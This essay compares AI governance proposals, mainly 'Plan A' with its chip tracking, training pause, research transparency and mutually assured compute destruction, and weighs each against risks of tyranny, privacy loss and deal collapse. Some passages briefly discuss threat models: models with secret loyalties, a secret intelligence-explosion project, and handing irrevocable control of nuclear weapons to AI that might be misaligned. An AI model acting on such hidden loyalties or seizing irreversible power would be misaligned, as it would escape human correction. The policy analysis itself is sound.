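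Under Plan A, the United States and China would begin by telling each other where their AI chips are. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains why this might work between governments that don't trust each other. Only a few companies design or make the chips, and most of the chips sit in data centres the size of small towns. Inspectors could trace the rest through sales records, and the planners estimate that they would find 98.5 per cent. The chips would then move to licensed sites that both countries could audit. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, explains the plan clearly but isn't neutral, because he contributed some of its text.

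Companies would stop training new models but keep running existing ones. After long negotiations, training would resume under what the planners call total research transparency. Companies would have to publish their algorithms and let outsiders study their models, though the weights would stay secret. The two countries would set a limit on AI capability and raise it together. In the mid-2030s they would pause at about the level of the best human experts and use those systems to work out how to align more powerful ones.

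They would also make it hard for either side to gain by breaking the deal. China would build its new data centres in Canada and the United States would build its own in Mongolia, so each side could easily reach the other's. If either side cheated, both would lose their new computing power. The planners call this mutually assured compute destruction.

The planners considered a long halt, which they call Plan S, and one of them wrote in the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement that it might be better than Plan A. Their dispute with MIRI is partly about how long a treaty can last. If a treaty had a 3 per cent chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 74 per cent chance of lasting ten years but only a 40 per cent chance of lasting thirty. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* explains that the planners expect even a well-run halt to break down, perhaps within a decade or so,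 and start another dangerous race. They also worry that if the halt went on long enough, someone could use the hidden 1.5 per cent of chips to build superintelligence in secret. People who trust treaties more, or who think that training better models early adds danger without helping safety, should prefer the halt.

In an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast, summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo estimates about a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe even if governments adopt his plan. The planners think there is only a 5 to 20 per cent chance that anything like the plan will happen.

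### Six plans, one table

Bullock, Hammond and Krier, who used the narrow corridor to explain how AI could upset the balance between state and society, start from a concern for liberty. They recommend technical safeguards, institutions that combine AI with meaningful human oversight, and regulation that adapts as the technology changes. In a single office, this would mean keeping a person responsible for decisions that a machine helps to make. This approach fits their diagnosis, because a state that used AI well without replacing its officials' judgement could become stronger without becoming despotic. But they don't specify how capable a model must be before a regulator has to stop it, or how much surveillance there must be before a legislature has to take a power away.

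| Plan | Who decides | Trigger | Action | Protection against abuse by those in control | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Narrow Path* | National regulators, then an international commission | Forbidden abilities, or no proof that a model won't use them | Refuse a licence or ban the system | Shared control among states and a tribunal | Later phases, with no fixed test |
| Aguirre | US executive, then licensing bodies | For example, 10^27 operations in training | Stop the run, then require a licence | Courts hear liability claims, but little else | Other countries refuse to join, or humanity decides to go on |
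| Barnett and Scher | Governments together | Political will, with compute limits in the later treaty | Halt frontier AI worldwide | Little, with a medium risk of lock-in | "Justified confidence" in safety |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | Each major power | A rival's bid for dominance | Sabotage, plus controls on chips and weights | Other states, but little for citizens | None set |
| Plan A | The US and China, each regulating its own companies | A practice that enough powerful states consider unsafe, or a breach of the deal | Ban the practice, pause, or destroy computing power | Public research and many competing developers | Longer pause, collapse of the deal, or handover to aligned AI |
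| Bullock and colleagues | Public bodies with human oversight | None set | Safeguards, hybrid institutions and adaptive rules | Human judgement and democratic control | Revision as AI changes |

The guess about the gaps holds best for ControlAI, Aguirre and MIRI. They specify fairly precisely what a developer may not do, but explain much less about how citizens can remove a regulator who misuses the ban. *Superintelligence Strategy* fits less well, because its main trigger is also vague. Bullock and colleagues fit the other half of the guess, though one plan is a very small sample. Harris's measures against dystopia also lacked levels, which is weak further evidence.

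Part of the explanation is how the planners weigh catastrophe against dystopia. A check on the people in control can also make the control fail, as with the signatures for Buterin's chips. Someone who thinks superintelligence will probably kill everyone won't accept much extra risk to guard against a bad regulator. Barnett and Scher seem to have made this choice deliberately in their ratings.

Many of the missing protections would reduce safety only slightly, however. Aguirre's cap could stay in force while a company appealed against it, with a court required to rule within a month. The licensing agency's powers could expire every two years unless Congress renewed them. The agency could also be required to publish its reasons for each refusal, with dangerous technical details removed. None of these rules would let a forbidden training run go ahead in the meantime. The renewal vote carries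 some risk because Congress might let a necessary cap expire, but it could reduce that risk by allowing a short extension while members negotiated.

### How far Plan A solves both problems

Plan A is the exception because it is nearly as specific about spreading power as about slowing AI down. Alexander reports in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that its authors expect about ten companies in three to six countries to each have at least a quarter as much computing power as the leading laboratory by 2035. Published algorithms would let those companies catch up, so no single company or president would hold a monopoly.

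The same openness would help to prevent a catastrophe. In Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, a METR staff member describes how hard it is to investigate AI companies from outside. METR had to justify each question in advance by explaining how it related to the risk of misaligned AI, and could not make open-ended requests, such as asking for a full description of the training process. If outsiders could see all the research, they could look for dangers that nobody had thought to ask about, and would have a better chance of finding a secret loyalty of the kind Davidson and colleagues fear.

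But the planners leave largely unsettled who decides which practices to ban. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical review, focuses on an episode set in 2031. A Chinese company finds a way for AI to keep learning after release, which would be very profitable but would undermine safety tests done before release. Chinese regulators think it's fine and American ones want to ban it. The two presidents bargain and threaten each other until China agrees to a ban. Under the plan, a practice is forbidden when most nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", consider it unsafe. The reviewer objects that countries sign agreements partly to avoid settling disputes by brute force.

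One of the planners replied that the group had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better procedure. He argued that transparency would still improve on the present even if governments had to improvise in each case. That is true if the deal holds. But two countries that can destroy each other's data centres badly need an agreed way to settle smaller disputes, and each would probably want to see it before signing.

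Privacy is another weak point. The plan includes zero data retention, meaning AI companies don't keep what users type. According to the reviewer, the plan would allow this in full for computing power equal to at most 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The equivalent of another 100 million chips could run with a weaker guarantee, and another 100 billion with none. If the world used all three allowances, only about one-millionth of its AI computing would have the full guarantee. The reviewer also finds no mechanism that would make either government respect that guarantee.

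Alexander compares the chip rules to American controls on addictive medicines, which require factories and pharmacies to register and accept inspections but haven't created a police state. The comparison works well for rules about where chips are, but less well for monitoring what people do with them, since a record of Xanax sales doesn't reveal the patient's thoughts. Alexander also notes that OpenAI staff already read some worrying conversations and debate whether to call the police. This shows that these conversations aren't private now, but not that Plan A would be better.

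A commenter on the review argued more generally that for every plan that spreads power, there is a similar plan that leaves out the safeguards and benefits the people carrying it out. For example, the United States and China could both gain by keeping the chip controls and dropping the privacy rules. Each country's inspectors would watch the other government's AI projects closely, but neither government has much reason to protect the other's citizens.

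The story also partly hides this danger because Kokotajlo's group assumes that America makes only good decisions. The website Algorism complains that "Plan A judges its AIs constantly and its humans almost never." The assumption is fair because the group wanted to show what good policy could achieve, but it means the story doesn't test the protections against a president who wants to abuse them. One reader of the announcement wondered why the American government doesn't simply take over the AI companies. A takeover would undo much of the plan's spreading of power.

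### What happens if the deal breaks

Tom Davidson, who led the study of AI-enabled coups, supports the basic idea of Plan A but thinks it could make a later race much worse. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, he points out that the world would keep adding chips while holding back the software. Computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The planners estimate that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly builds better AI, about five times faster.

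A hundredfold increase is two tenfold increases, so an explosion that would have taken a year could take about two weeks in 2033. By 2040 it could take 14 hours. The plan prevents a monopoly by helping more companies and countries catch up, so more of them would also be able to start an explosion and set off a race.

The promise to destroy the computing power is supposed to prevent this, but Davidson doubts that governments would keep it. Under nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation stops each side from attacking. Here, that fear would discourage a country from destroying a cheat's data centres, because it would then lose its own. By the 2030s, it might also have to destroy most of its rival's economy, including chip factories and robots, and accept the same loss at home. Companies would lobby hard against that.

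He suggests, as a possible fix, giving AI systems the power to bomb the data centres automatically when they detect a violation. This might make the threat more believable, but it would remove the people who could notice a false alarm. It would also give these systems a military power that many critics of authoritarian AI would want humans to keep.

Davidson's alternative looks better. The world could ban new AI chips and data centres first, and let software improve slowly. If this proved less safe, governments could still build the data centres later, but it would be very hard to demolish ones that people had come to rely on. Davidson isn't sure that improving software would be safer, because larger models with readable reasoning may be easier to check than smaller ones whose reasoning people can't read. Secret projects could also steal software more easily than chips.

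The plan's ending might be irreversible. Around 2040, if everyone is confident that AI is aligned, governments would give it final control over things like nuclear weapons. Alexander explains that elected leaders would still make ordinary policy, but the AI would refuse to help with a coup. That would be an excellent protection if the AI really were aligned. But if it weren't, or if people later changed their minds about what it should refuse, they might be unable to take the power back. Kokotajlo allows the pause to continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved, so 2040 isn't a deadline.

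### Is AI a normal technology?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject much of the reasoning behind these plans. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to change society greatly, but over decades, because organisations have to redesign their work before they can use it well. They don't think a system automatically gains power over the world by becoming more capable in a laboratory. They expect people to keep control through familiar methods such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system can access.

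Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience to nonproliferation. As training gets cheaper, more people can build any given model, so governments would need ever more intrusive controls to stop its spread. Those controls would also leave a few companies in charge, and a flaw in one of their models could affect everyone who depended on it. Narayanan and Kapoor would put more defences close to where harm occurs. For example, a model can't distinguish a marketer's request for a persuasive email from a fraudster's, but an email provider can check where the message came from and how many people received it.

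If they are right, most of these plans would cause a lot of harm for little benefit. In the expected-loss calculation, a control that hardly changes the chance of catastrophe isn't worth even a small increase in the chance of tyranny. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten similarly complained that Plan A would delay useful inventions for no reason. Another thought the plan had value even without superintelligence, because ordinary competition could still concentrate power. But this commenter wanted the planners to say more about what to do if AI's self-improvement stalled.

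Barnett and Scher reply that defence can't always keep up. They think making a biological weapon is much easier than defending against one, so they are pessimistic about relying on defensive technology. Alexander answers that governments wouldn't adopt Plan A until an intelligence explosion was clearly close, and could take cheap, reversible steps before then. Kokotajlo suggests tracking chips, protecting whistleblowers and requiring companies to use perhaps 80 per cent of their computing power to serve customers, which would leave less for building better AI. If AI turned out to be a normal technology, a government could stop there. But neither the planners' supporters nor Narayanan and Kapoor have settled what observation would prove the other side right.

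The Hugging Face breach partly supports each side. It happened before any business had adopted the agents, so slow adoption doesn't protect people from everything. But the defender was monitoring its own systems and disclosed the attack before the developer had traced it.

### The case for open models

Defenders of open weights object that keeping models closed creates the concentration of power that the narrow path is meant to avoid. A company can't withdraw a downloaded model because it dislikes a customer, and a government can't see what someone does with it on their own computer. Independent researchers can study the model without asking permission. CFG's *Advanced AI possible futures* describes a world in which smaller, cheaper models run locally and suit different languages and communities. In one version this makes society more resilient, but in another it leads to cyberattacks and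 a backlash.

Plan A would stop companies from training new open-weight models after 2030, though it wouldn't search for old copies. Plan A argues that anyone can strip the safeguards from published weights, that terrorists could use a sufficiently capable model to design a biological weapon, and that a secret project could use the weights to start an intelligence explosion. It proposes open algorithms instead. Any company with enough chips could use the published research to train a comparable model, so people would still have several suppliers in different countries.

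That would protect competition between companies better than it would protect dissidents, who can run a downloaded model at home but can't spend billions of dollars training their own. Alexander accepts that the ban would restrict freedom, and worries that a government might adopt it without requiring companies to publish their algorithms. He also doubts that many companies will keep giving models away once they cost $10 billion to train, in which case the ban would change less than it seems.

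The strength of the argument for open models depends on what the models can do. A society can recover more easily from the release of a hacking model than from the release of one that helps design pathogens. A government that trusted its tests could therefore allow open weights except for models whose biological capabilities tested above a set threshold. The planner who answered the critical review thought that Plan A would still work "OK" without the ban on open weights and with much more private use. If he's right, the planners could remove two of the plan's clearest restrictions on liberty and keep most of its protection against a race.
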